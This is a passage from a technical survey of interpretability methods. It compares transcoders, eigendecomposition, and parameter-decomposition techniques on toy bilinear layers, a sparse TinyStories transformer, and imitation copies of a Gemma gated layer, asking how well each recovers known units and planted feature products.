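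Superposition adds a choice that such a study would have to settle. In the earlier example with a distractor, the two readings are 1.1 and 0.1, and the layer outputs 0.11 although the planted product is zero. A latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ from these readings outputs 0.2, which is worse than the layer's own error. With 0-or-1 features, training could instead find

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

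which still outputs 1 when both features are active and now outputs 0 on the input with the distractor. This latent recovers the planted interaction more cleanly than the layer computes it. The sparsity penalty favours it, while the reconstruction loss favours a dictionary that also models the interference, so the result may depend on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

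## Decomposing the weights: eigenvectors and parameter decomposition

A transcoder replaces the layer with ReLU latents, so it has to approximate the layer's multiplication. Methods that decompose the weights keep that multiplication and avoid the approximation error, but dividing the weights into the right components is difficult.

### A known rule in a bilinear classifier

Pearce and colleagues tested eigendecomposition on a bilinear network trained on a task with a known rule. The task came from a challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023, and it involved labeling images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The correct label was "true" if an image closely resembled either a specific target image of a "1" or its complement (the same image with light and dark reversed), and "false" otherwise. Researchers who solved the original challenge had combined several methods and relied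 on the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the original architecture, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and looked only at its weights.

The output direction was the "true" output minus the "false" output. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the others were close to zero. Inputs that resemble the target have a large positive projection onto the corresponding eigenvector, and inputs that resemble the complement have a large negative one. The layer squares the projection, so both raise the "true" output. This eigenvector alone was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images, for example by penalizing diagonal strokes. They disappeared with stronger regularization, which reduces how much a network fits noise in its training data.

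The network needed biases to learn the rule well. Without them, doubling the brightness of an image multiplies the output by four and never changes its sign, so the layer cannot compare a similarity with a fixed threshold. It can only compare one quadratic quantity with another. To check whether the cosine between an image $x$ and a target $t$ of length one exceeds $c$ in magnitude, for example, it could use

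$$Q = tt^{\top} - c^2 I.$$

This matrix has one eigenvalue of $1 - c^2$ and the rest are $-c^2$, so the spectrum would no longer have a single nonzero eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues found that networks without biases instead learned quadratic regularities in the training images that generalised poorly. With biases, the network learned a negative constant, as a threshold requires.

Regularisation also affects how readable the eigenvectors are. In earlier work on ordinary digit recognition, Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the input of every layer during training. Accuracy rose from 98.05 to 98.34 percent, and large weights at the edges of the eigenvector images disappeared. Edge pixels are rarely lit, so their weights hardly affect the training loss, but eigendecomposition treats them like any other weights. A trained toy model could have the same problem if its inputs rarely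 vary along some directions.

The known rule was also an easy case. It squares a single reading, so its eigenvector coincides with the direction to be recovered, which is not true of a planted product. Sparse features add another risk. If features 1 and 2 never occur together, then

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

on every input, so training may store two unrelated squares as one eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues expected this kind of mixing. If each digit filled only one quarter of the image, they wrote, the eigenvectors would probably combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters.

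Computing eigenvectors also requires an output direction. When none is available, Pearce and colleagues flatten the bilinear tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then take its singular value decomposition. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix. If the planted products use separate features, have perpendicular output directions and differ in strength, the decomposition recovers each product's output direction and interaction matrix. Products of equal strength have equal singular values, so the decomposition can return arbitrary mixtures of them.

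### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition uses inputs as well as weights, so it can separate the weights required for a given input from the rest. It also drops the requirement that the parts be perpendicular. In the attribution-based version from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, each component $P_c$ has as many entries as the network's full parameter vector $\theta^*$.

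To estimate how much a component matters for an input, the method multiplies it by the gradient of each output $f_o$ with respect to the parameters, and combines the results over the $d_L$ outputs:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\Big(\sum_{n}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_n}\,P_{c,n}\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum is a linear estimate of how output $o$ would change if the component were removed. The method adds the components with the largest attributions to form the parameter vector $\kappa(x)$, then runs the network again with these parameters.

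Three losses train the components. Up to a constant factor, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} &= \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2, \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} &= D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\, f(x,\kappa(x))\big), \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} &= \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{\ell,m} |\lambda_{c,\ell,m}|^p.
\end{aligned}$$

The faithfulness loss makes the components sum to the original weights. The minimality loss measures the difference $D$ between the original output and the output using only the selected components. In the simplicity loss, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for selected components and 0 for others, and $\lambda_{c,\ell,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $\ell$. With $p$ between 0 and 1, the penalty pushes most singular values towards zero, which favours low-rank components that occupy few layers.

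Suppose a single component holds both rows and the output column of a bilinear unit that computes $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)\,p$. Gradient attribution then estimates the effect of removing the component as three times the true effect, because each of the three vectors contributes one copy of the unit's output to the estimate. This factor does not change the ranking of components that each hold a complete product. The estimate is also correctly zero if one of the two features is absent and there is no interference.

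These losses still allow a decomposition unrelated to the network's mechanisms. Suppose someone trains many unrelated expert networks, each of which reproduces the original outputs on one kind of input, and sets the last component to the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components sum to the original weights, and any input needs only one expert. To exclude this case, the paper requires that an input's unneeded components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The expert decomposition fails this test because removing only some of the experts would change the output. Checking every combination is infeasible, so the method uses gradient attributions as an approximation.

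### Random removals in place of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests the removals directly, on the rank-one parts of each weight matrix $M$,

$$M \approx \sum_c \omega_c \rho_c^{\top},$$

where part $c$ reads direction $\rho_c$ and writes direction $\omega_c$. A small trained network predicts each part's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the part's own reading $\rho_c \cdot a$ of the vector $a$ that enters the matrix. The method then multiplies each part by a random mask

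$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays in place, one with importance 0 keeps a random fraction of its strength, and one with importance 0.95 loses at most 5 percent.

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{c} |g_c(x)|^p.$$

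Faithfulness has the same meaning as before. The reconstruction term compares the original output with the output of the masked network. The layerwise term makes the same comparison with only one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The last term penalizes importance, because without it the method could mark every part as necessary on every input.

Unlike the earlier method, this one doesn't require guessing how many components each input uses. It also sends gradients through all the components, so one that is wrongly marked as unimportant can still improve. Storing rank-one components takes far less memory than storing many copies of the whole network.

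### Results on superposition toys

Both methods were tested on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$. The natural ground truth has one part per feature, containing that feature's column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix decompositions cannot find these parts because they return at most as many terms as the matrix's rank. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, they return at most two terms.

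The stochastic method's paper added a harder variant in which an identity matrix between the two steps copies the hidden vector. A correct decomposition should leave this matrix as one block that every input uses, however many features pass through it. In the 5-feature version, the block needs two rank-one parts in addition to the five for the features. The scores below compare learned parts with the columns of $W$.

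| Toy model | Attribution-based: MMCS | Attribution-based: L2 ratio | Stochastic: MMCS | Stochastic: L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In two dimensions, the MMCS figures are barely above chance, which is about 0.98 for the 20 parts available to the stochastic method in the 5-feature run. The length ratio is more informative here because 15 of the 20 parts ended up with almost no weight, and a match with one of these would have lowered the ratio far below 1.

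The attribution-based components were 7 to 11 percent too short. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests that this may be due to a conflict between its losses, since the simplicity penalty grows with a component's singular values while the minimality loss favors components that absorb small amounts of interference from other features. The stochastic method penalizes importance rather than weight size, which removes this pressure to shrink.

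The attribution-based method needed extensive tuning. It found the right answer only in a narrow range of settings and was especially sensitive to the number of components it kept. On the 5-feature model, it worked only with attributions computed from the sum of the components instead of from the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports less tuning and consistent results across random seeds on the toy models of superposition.

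### An answer key in doubt

The compressed-computation model, with its 100 functions and 50 neurons, was a harder test. It still shows whether a method can separate computations that share neurons, although Bhagat and colleagues later traced its low loss to an unplanned linear term. The attribution-based method started with 130 components, because some always stopped being used during training, and found one for each of the 100 inputs. Removing half the components usually changed the output little if those for the active inputs remained. But some components also contained part of a second input's computation, and removing one of these could cause a large error when that input was active.

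The stochastic and attribution-based methods both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one per input. The attribution-based method also split the output matrix by input, but the stochastic method split it into 50 parts that are used together for nearly all inputs, equivalent to a single block of rank 50. The later paper attributes the attribution-based result to a poor choice of how many components to keep.

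No one had planted the output matrix's mechanism, so there was no known correct answer to check the results against, and the researchers had been unsure beforehand which result to expect. The stochastic method's answer also depends on the importance penalty $\beta_3$. With a very small penalty, several parts of the input matrix responded to each input. With a very large one, the output matrix split into roughly one part per input, much like the attribution-based result, but the importances fell well below 1 and reconstruction error rose. An analyst can at least treat that rise in error as a warning without knowing the correct answer.

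The researchers then spread the same kind of computation over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, the attribution-based method still found components that spanned both, but more of them combined two inputs. It worked poorly on deeper models. The stochastic method also worked on a three-layer model with 51 neurons and 102 inputs, but its results there varied with the random seed. Because each of its parts belongs to one matrix, the researchers had to group the parts across layers by hand, using their knowledge of the task.

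### Decomposing only part of a network

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the cost by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs. Everything else goes into a catch-all component, defined for each matrix as the original weights minus the sum of the parts. The masked matrix is

$$M' = \sum_c m_c\,\omega_c\rho_c^{\top} + m_{\Delta}\Big(M - \sum_c \omega_c\rho_c^{\top}\Big).$$

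On target inputs, the method chooses the masks, including $m_{\Delta}$, that degrade the output most, so the parts must reproduce the output without relying on the catch-all. On other inputs, $m_{\Delta}$ is always 1. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of input, which pushes any mechanism the model never uses on target inputs into the catch-all.

Including the other inputs matters because target inputs alone leave much of the decomposition undetermined. In the 5-feature model with the identity matrix, a decomposition trained only on feature 2 could fill the weights for the other four features with arbitrary values, since no input used them. The targeted method avoided this and found one part per matrix, which for the identity matrix was only the slice that copies feature 2's hidden direction. When the target contained three features, the method recovered the whole block.

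On the compressed-computation model, targeting three inputs produced exactly three parts in the input matrix. Training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500 and worked with as few as 5 available parts, compared with at least 100 for a full decomposition.

The targeted method can miss redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number and made it learn the task separately in two attention layers. Either layer could do the task alone, so the decomposition left many of the relevant parts in the catch-all. A planted bilinear layer with a linear readout should not have this problem, because removing one of two copies of a product would halve the output.

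Merging is a greater danger for planted products. If two parts of one matrix are always active together at constant strength on the target inputs, the method may combine them. Consider a layer with two units that compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, and suppose the target inputs always contain all four features at strength 1. Merging the parts within each input matrix makes both units compute

$$\tfrac14 (x_1 + x_3)(x_2 + x_4).$$

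This is correct on the target inputs, but each unit now contains four products at quarter strength, including the unplanted $x_1x_4$ and $x_2x_3$. None of them would pass the threshold of 1/2 for a recovered interaction. An experimenter who targets two products therefore needs inputs on which each occurs without the other.

### Searching for the worst removals

Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination of removals. The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which the targeted method builds on, therefore searches for bad combinations with gradient ascent. Its loss has five terms:

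$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The first two terms compare the original output with the output under the worst masks found and under random masks. The importance term is the same as before. The last term keeps the leftover weights (again, the original matrix minus its parts) small. The method also masks the leftover, so it can't contain anything important.

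The frequency term is new and addresses a weakness of rank-one parts. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and if they are never active together, the importance penalty is the same whether they share a part or not. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one part served two computations depending on whether its reading was strongly positive or strongly negative. The new term is

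$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac1N \sum_{c}\sum_{x} |g_c(x)|^p \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{x'} |g_c(x')|^p\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ run over the $N$ token positions in a batch. The logarithm makes each use of a part more expensive the more often the batch uses it. If two mechanisms are each active at 100 positions and never together, sharing one part gives a sum of $200\log_2 201$, or about 1,530, and separate parts give $200\log_2 101$, or about 1,332.

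Requiring a decomposition to withstand adversarial removal of its unused parts can be too strict. In superposition, unused parts add small interference errors that mostly cancel. With 1,000 unused parts that each add an error of size $\epsilon$ and random sign, the total is typically about $32\epsilon$. An adversary that removes all the negative errors leaves about $500\epsilon$. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that requiring full robustness could rule out decompositions they would consider correct, and they have no settled rule for how much to require. Bilinear layers are exposed to this problem because they have no threshold to suppress small errors.

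### The parts of a planted product

None of these versions appears to have been tested on a bilinear or gated toy layer. The MLP toys above use ReLUs, and the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decompose has GELU layers without gates. The closest test uses a hand-coded network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that computes a gated trigonometric function. The gate multiplies the function by a feature that is either 0 or 1, so the network does not test products of features that vary in strength.

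The algebra does show what a correct answer would look like. If hidden unit $r$ holds the planted triple $(i, j, k)$ and $e_r$ is that unit's coordinate direction, the product's two input rows and one output column form the rank-one parts

$$e_r d_i^{\top} \text{ in } W, \qquad e_r d_j^{\top} \text{ in } V, \qquad u_k e_r^{\top} \text{ in } P.$$

A layer with 50 planted products on separate features therefore has 150 parts to find and sort into 50 groups of three. Finding the parts is a weak test here, because splitting the matrices neuron by neuron already recovers them.

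Storing the product as a difference of squares makes a better test. Let two units compute $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, and let the output subtract one from the other, which gives $x_1x_2$. No unit now reads a single feature. But both input matrices can still be written as

$$\tfrac12 (e_1 + e_2)\,d_1^{\top} + \tfrac12 (e_1 - e_2)\,d_2^{\top},$$

so each splits into one part that reads feature 1 and one that reads feature 2. The output matrix needs only one part, $u(e_1 - e_2)^{\top}$.

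The removal test should favour this split over the neuron-by-neuron one. When only feature 1 is active, the two squares are equal and cancel. With the feature-reading parts, any masks scale both squares equally, so the output stays at zero and all the parts can be marked unimportant. With neuron-by-neuron parts, random masks would shrink the two squares by different amounts, so they would no longer cancel, and the method would have to mark those parts as important even when the product is zero. Parameter decomposition could therefore recover the planted directions exactly, whereas the eigenvectors have a cosine of 0.71 with them. No one has yet checked whether training finds this solution.

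### Grouping the parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* explains why parts that are active together belong in one component by counting the bits needed to describe which parts an input uses. With $C$ components, naming one takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and giving the strength of one rank-one part takes $\alpha$ bits. Describing two active parts takes $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits if they are separate components, but only $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ if they form one. However, the merged component takes $2\alpha$ bits for strengths even when an input uses only one of its parts. Bushnaq and colleagues turn this idea into an explicit clustering algorithm, which the stochastic method lacks.

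Whether such clustering can group a planted product depends on how the method predicts importance. Suppose features 1 and 2 are each active on 5 percent of inputs, independently, and the strength of each has the same distribution whether or not the other is active. Removing either feature's row matters only when both features are active, which happens on 0.25 percent of inputs. But the stochastic method predicts the importance of feature 1's row only from that row's own reading, which contains no information about feature 2. To protect the product when it occurs, the method has to mark the row as important on every input where feature 1 is active, and likewise for feature 2's row. Only the output column is marked as important on just the 0.25 percent of inputs where both are active, because its reading is the product itself.

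The importances of the two rows are then statistically independent, although the rows belong to the same product. Keeping the three parts separate requires an average of $0.1025(\log_2 C + \alpha)$ bits per input. A single component would be active on 9.75 percent of inputs and require an average of $0.0975(\log_2 C + 3\alpha)$ bits. Grouping the parts would therefore use fewer bits only if $\log_2 C$ were more than 38 times $\alpha$. Even at one bit per strength, that would require about 275 billion components.

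A better importance function removes this obstacle. Bushnaq and colleagues predict importance with a transformer that receives the original network's hidden activations from all layers, so the prediction for one row can depend on both features. If the predictions are accurate, all three parts are important on the same 0.25 percent of inputs, and grouping them always saves bits. Separate products that always occur together remain hard to tell apart. A participant in the forum discussion *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to have trouble with circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position, or whose activity is perfectly correlated.

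Features that appear in several products complicate the grouping. If feature 1 has a row in $W$ for both unit 1 and unit 2, one part $(e_1 + e_2)\,d_1^{\top}$ can serve both products, but a clustering that puts each part in a single group cannot represent this sharing. The frequency term favours splitting the part in two when the products rarely occur together. But in the stochastic method, both halves would be important whenever feature 1 is active, so the penalty favours keeping them merged.

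For a bilinear layer, an analyst could also group the parts without any data. Bushnaq and colleagues do something similar for attention, where the score between two tokens multiplies a reading of one by a reading of the other. They measure how strongly a part of the query matrix interacts with a part of the key matrix mainly by the dot product of the two write directions, after adjusting for the tokens' distance, the parts' scale and their usual sign. The counterpart for a bilinear layer involves one part from each of its three matrices:

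$$T_{cc'c''} = \sum_r \omega^{W}_{c,r}\;\omega^{V}_{c',r}\;\rho^{P}_{c'',r}.$$

Each such triple contributes $T_{cc'c''}$ times the product of its two input readings, along the output part's direction, and these contributions sum exactly to the layer's output. When each unit holds one product, $T$ is 1 for the three parts of a planted product and 0 for every other combination. For the difference of squares, $T$ is 1/2 for each of the two ways to take one feature from $W$ and the other from $V$, and 0 for a feature paired with itself. The two halves add up to the planted strength of 1, so an experimenter could calculate interaction precision and recall directly from $T$.

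Gated and ReLU layers have no such exact list, and Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of how parts interact at the activation functions. In their main analyses, they trace how strongly one part influences another on a given input, which does not show what function connects them.

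## Language models with known units

Planted toy models have a known ground truth, but their inputs are much simpler than text. Ordinary language models lack a known ground truth, so some researchers treat the neurons in one layer of a trained language model as the ground truth. They then check whether a second network that imitates the layer ends up with the same neurons. This ground truth is exact, but it comes from training rather than from an experimenter.

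### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

The model in *Sparse Transformer* has five layers and a running vector of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

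Each neuron reads along a row of $V_{\text{in}}$ and writes a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors with known strengths. On average, a neuron is active at one token in 1,024.

This sparsity requires a much wider layer than a dense model needs, since a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, all free to fire, has about the same validation loss. The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels and chose the sparsest one in which few neurons were useless. In that model, 3.5 percent of neurons almost never fired. Doubling the width raised that share to 22.9 percent.

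Another way to make a model interpretable is to set most of its weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the parts needed for a simple task are about 16 times smaller in such a model than in a dense model with similar loss. The TopK model is more convenient for scoring a dictionary because it provides a complete list of units for every layer, whereas those parts come from pruning the sparse model separately for each task.

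### Known neurons and true features

The neurons are the units that the layer adds up. To test whether each one is also a feature, meaning a single property of the input, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use only the description to pick out which of 20 other passages activated it. Over 100 neurons, its accuracy was 86.6 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the dense model with equal loss and 50 percent for guessing.

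Small groups of neurons also account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Eleven neurons on their own preserve about 95 percent of that probability, and removing them leaves about 20 percent. Other predictions are more redundant. For one sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons preserve 96 percent of the original probability, but 90 percent remains without them, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction.

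These results make the neurons a reasonable reference, but they don't show where one feature ends and another begins. One neuron in the first layer responds most strongly to "good" and "great" and more weakly to "fun" and "sure", so it could represent one property or several. Training may also have divided one property between two neurons. If two neurons with perpendicular write vectors of equal length always fired together at equal strength, an SAE could replace them with one latent. That latent would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each neuron's write vector, even though the layer's outputs could not reveal that there were two neurons. A method can therefore score low against known neurons because it divided the features differently or because it failed to find them.

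### Transcoders and SAEs on the same layer

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the model's third MLP layer. The SAE learned to reconstruct the layer's output, and the transcoder learned to predict that output from the layer's input. Each had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time, to match the layer exactly.

The transcoder's write vectors had an MMCS of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. Its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower, at about 1 percent of the output's variance compared with nearly 4 percent for the SAE. The researchers repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings, using three random seeds for each.

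| Setting | Transcoder MMCS | SAE MMCS | SAE error relative to transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 3.8 times |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 2.9 times |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 3.6 times |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 4.6 times |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 1.5 times |

The transcoder scored best in every setting, and scores varied by no more than about 0.0002 between seeds. But the seeds changed only the dictionaries, and all the results come from one layer of one language model.

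For 8,192 random latents in 256 dimensions, the chance formula gives an MMCS of about 0.27, and the exact value is closer to 0.24. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1 gives about 0.62 for the transcoder and 0.30 for the SAE. The transcoder's score is then roughly twice the SAE's, whereas it is 53 percent higher in raw cosines. The true chance level may be higher, because the calculation assumes that the neurons' write vectors are spread evenly over all directions. If they lay in a 128-dimensional subspace, random latents in that subspace would score about 0.33.

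An average also doesn't show how recovery is distributed. A score of 0.709 could mean that the transcoder found 62 percent of the write vectors exactly and matched the rest at chance level, or that it found nearly all of them approximately. Counting the neurons that score above a high threshold would distinguish these cases.

The transcoder recovered read vectors less well than write vectors, with an MMCS of 0.564. The two scores come from separate matchings, so a latent could match the read vector of one neuron and the write vector of another and still raise both scores. On a planted layer, interaction precision and recall are meant to catch this kind of pairing error.

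### The advantage of having the same form

The transcoder and the layer both read along fixed directions, keep the eight largest readings and add up the corresponding write vectors. The transcoder could therefore copy the layer perfectly, which might explain why it won. *Sparse Transformer* argues that the layer suits the SAE just as well, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list that the SAE's decoder could contain. It adds that the transcoder kept its lead even when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's.

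An SAE that contains the right vectors can still fail, though, because its encoder must identify from the sum which eight were used. Suppose the write vectors are random unit vectors and the SAE reads along them. If seven neurons are active at strength 1 and an eighth at strength 0.5, interference gives each inactive latent a typical reading of about 0.17. With more than 8,000 inactive latents, about 12 would read above 0.5 by chance, so the SAE could easily select the wrong latent in place of the eighth neuron. A transcoder with the true read vectors avoids this problem because it takes the same readings as the layer.

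The robustness checks change how many readings survive, but they do not remove this advantage, because the transcoder still reads linearly and applies a cutoff, as the layer does. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that access to a layer's input helps when the layer's units resemble transcoder latents. A bilinear layer would be a harder test, because the transcoder would still have access to the input but its latents would no longer resemble the layer's units.

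### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

The same model also lets researchers watch polysemantic neurons form. The researchers trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron sparse layer. The dense copy left 7.8 percent of the output's variance unexplained. To see how each sparse neuron was represented in the dense layer, they averaged each dense neuron's activity over the tokens where that sparse neuron was active, then converted the averages into shares that sum to 1.

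About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity linked to a given sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for the same share of the activity linked to a given dense neuron. For example, one dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons.

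The figures of 20 and 150 roughly imply each other. If 8,192 sparse neurons each spread over 20 dense ones, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each dense neuron. The links also reflect activity at the same token, and a linked dense neuron may not perform the sparse neuron's function. Eight sparse neurons are active at every token, so the method links a dense neuron to all eight even if it performs the function of only one.

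The weights offer more direct evidence. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the vectors of its linked sparse neurons, weighted by the strength of each link. This average had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the dense neuron's own vector, for both reading and writing vectors, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the links. The dense neurons are therefore partly mixtures of sparse ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. This mixing resembles the codewords that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in their toy network, where several neurons serve each input and each neuron serves several inputs.

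The dense copy could also serve as a harder test for transcoders than the sparse layer, where every unit has its own neuron. A transcoder would have to separate units that share neurons in the copy, and the experimenter could still score it against the original 8,192 units.

### Copying a gated layer from Gemma

The neurons in the sparse model add and threshold their inputs but never multiply them. The closest existing test for units that do multiply is an experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained new gated layers to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. They used layer 17, a GeGLU layer with 10,240 neurons and 2,560 input dimensions, and trained each copy on about 330 million tokens of web text with squared error as the only loss.

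This experiment is close to a test of planted products because strongly active gated neurons are nearly bilinear and the copies consist of the same kind of unit. The two read directions of a Gemma neuron are also roughly perpendicular, like those of a planted product whose features do not overlap. Random neurons in 2,560 dimensions would typically reach a best cosine of less than 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.7, so chance matches are not a concern.

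As reported in the earlier section on transcoders, the full-width copy matched 72.6 percent of the original neurons, and halving the width three times reduced this to 28.2, 6.3 and 0.9 percent. Matches fell much faster than width, so having fewer neurons does not fully explain the drop. If every match involved a different new neuron, matched neurons would make up 73 percent of the full-width copy, 56 percent of the half-width copy, and 25 and 7 percent of the two narrowest. Most neurons in the two narrowest copies therefore did something other than copy original neurons, yet even the narrowest copy explained about 85 percent of the output's variance.

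*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) gives a different theoretical prediction for a simpler case, in which a network with one hidden layer imitates a wider one. The analysis assumes independent Gaussian inputs and a wide network whose neurons have perpendicular read directions and equal importance. For one smooth activation function, the paper proves that in the best arrangement of copies and averages, all but one of the narrow network's neurons each copy one neuron of the wide network, and the last averages the rest. In simulations, narrow networks ended up either in this arrangement or with every neuron approximately copying a different neuron of the wide network.

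By that account, a half-width copy of the Gemma layer should match about half of the original neurons, not 28 percent. But the Gemma layer has four neurons per input dimension, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and they differ greatly in importance. A planted bilinear layer could show which of these differences leads to mixing, because an experimenter can vary feature overlap and the frequency of each product separately.

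### Which neurons survive

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best predictor of a match was activation energy, the average of a neuron's squared activation over held-out text. This energy varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the layer. A randomly chosen matched neuron has higher energy than a randomly chosen unmatched one 73 percent of the time in the widest copy and 94 percent of the time in the narrowest. Low-energy neurons are matched less often because a copy with limited room can leave them out with little increase in squared error.

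Planted products are harder to recover than their parent features because they are rarer. An experimenter could plant products at a wide range of frequencies and measure the frequency below which recovery begins to fail.

A copy may also reproduce some of a neuron's effect without having a matching neuron. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the layer's output along the neuron's write direction. They took the difference in mean output between tokens where the neuron was among the 32 most active and all other tokens, then divided it by the standard deviation. They counted the neuron as represented if the copy kept at least 70 percent of the original's value. In the quarter-width copy, 7 percent of the original neurons were represented without a match in the weights, almost as many as the 9 percent that had a match under a looser threshold.

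The evidence that these unmatched neurons are really present is weak. A linear regression on the copy's activations explained 86 percent of the variance in the activity of a typical matched neuron and 62 percent for a typical neuron that was represented but unmatched. It still explained 53 percent for neurons of similar energy that were neither matched nor represented.

The opening bracket neuron described earlier shows how correlation can produce such an effect. On 87 of the 100 tokens where the copy's em dash neuron fired most strongly, the original bracket neuron was among the 32 most active in its layer. If an experimenter samples planted pairs independently, one product cannot serve as a proxy for another in this way.

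### Why a full-width copy falls short

The full-width copy had room for every neuron, so it may have failed to match 27 percent of them because training got stuck. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained small ungated networks to imitate others of known size. For one target with four hidden neurons, none of 20 networks of the same size reached zero error. To get around this, they trained several wider networks and grouped the neurons by their read vectors. Vectors that recurred across the networks usually belonged to the target, while those of spare neurons did not recur. The method identified 118 of 150 targets when the networks were four times as wide as the target.

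In their experiments, targets with more neurons per input dimension were harder to learn, especially those with at least one neuron per dimension. The Gemma layer has four per dimension, so it may be hard to learn even for a copy with enough neurons. Training several wider gated copies would show how many of the missing neurons reappear.

The layer's function probably contains enough information to identify its units. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered the units of isolated gated layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models almost exactly, using only the layers' responses to inputs they chose. Inputs from natural text are not chosen this way, and two different sets of neurons may behave almost identically on them. The missing matches are therefore more likely to come from training or from the limits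 of the data than from a basic ambiguity in gated layers. In a planted model, the experimenter controls the inputs and can separate these causes.

Even a perfect score would provide little information about features. Gemma's neurons are often polysemantic, so a copy that reproduced every mixed neuron would score perfectly, while a dictionary that separated the mixtures into single properties would score lower. The experiment also tests only whether imitation recovers near-bilinear units, not whether an SAE or a transcoder does.

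A match does not guarantee the right product either. Because Shabalin and Piotrowski define a gated neuron's read direction as the sum or difference of its two weight vectors, different products can share one. Suppose an original unit computes $x_1 x_2$, and a new unit reads $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ in both branches. The two weight vectors add up to $(1, 1)$ in each case, so the sums match perfectly. But in the bilinear approximation, the new unit computes

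$$\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 = \tfrac14 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_2^2,$$

which contains the original product at half strength along with two squares that the original lacks. With a planted bilinear layer, an experimenter could detect the error by comparing the symmetrised tensors.

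## Tests on ordinary language-model MLPs

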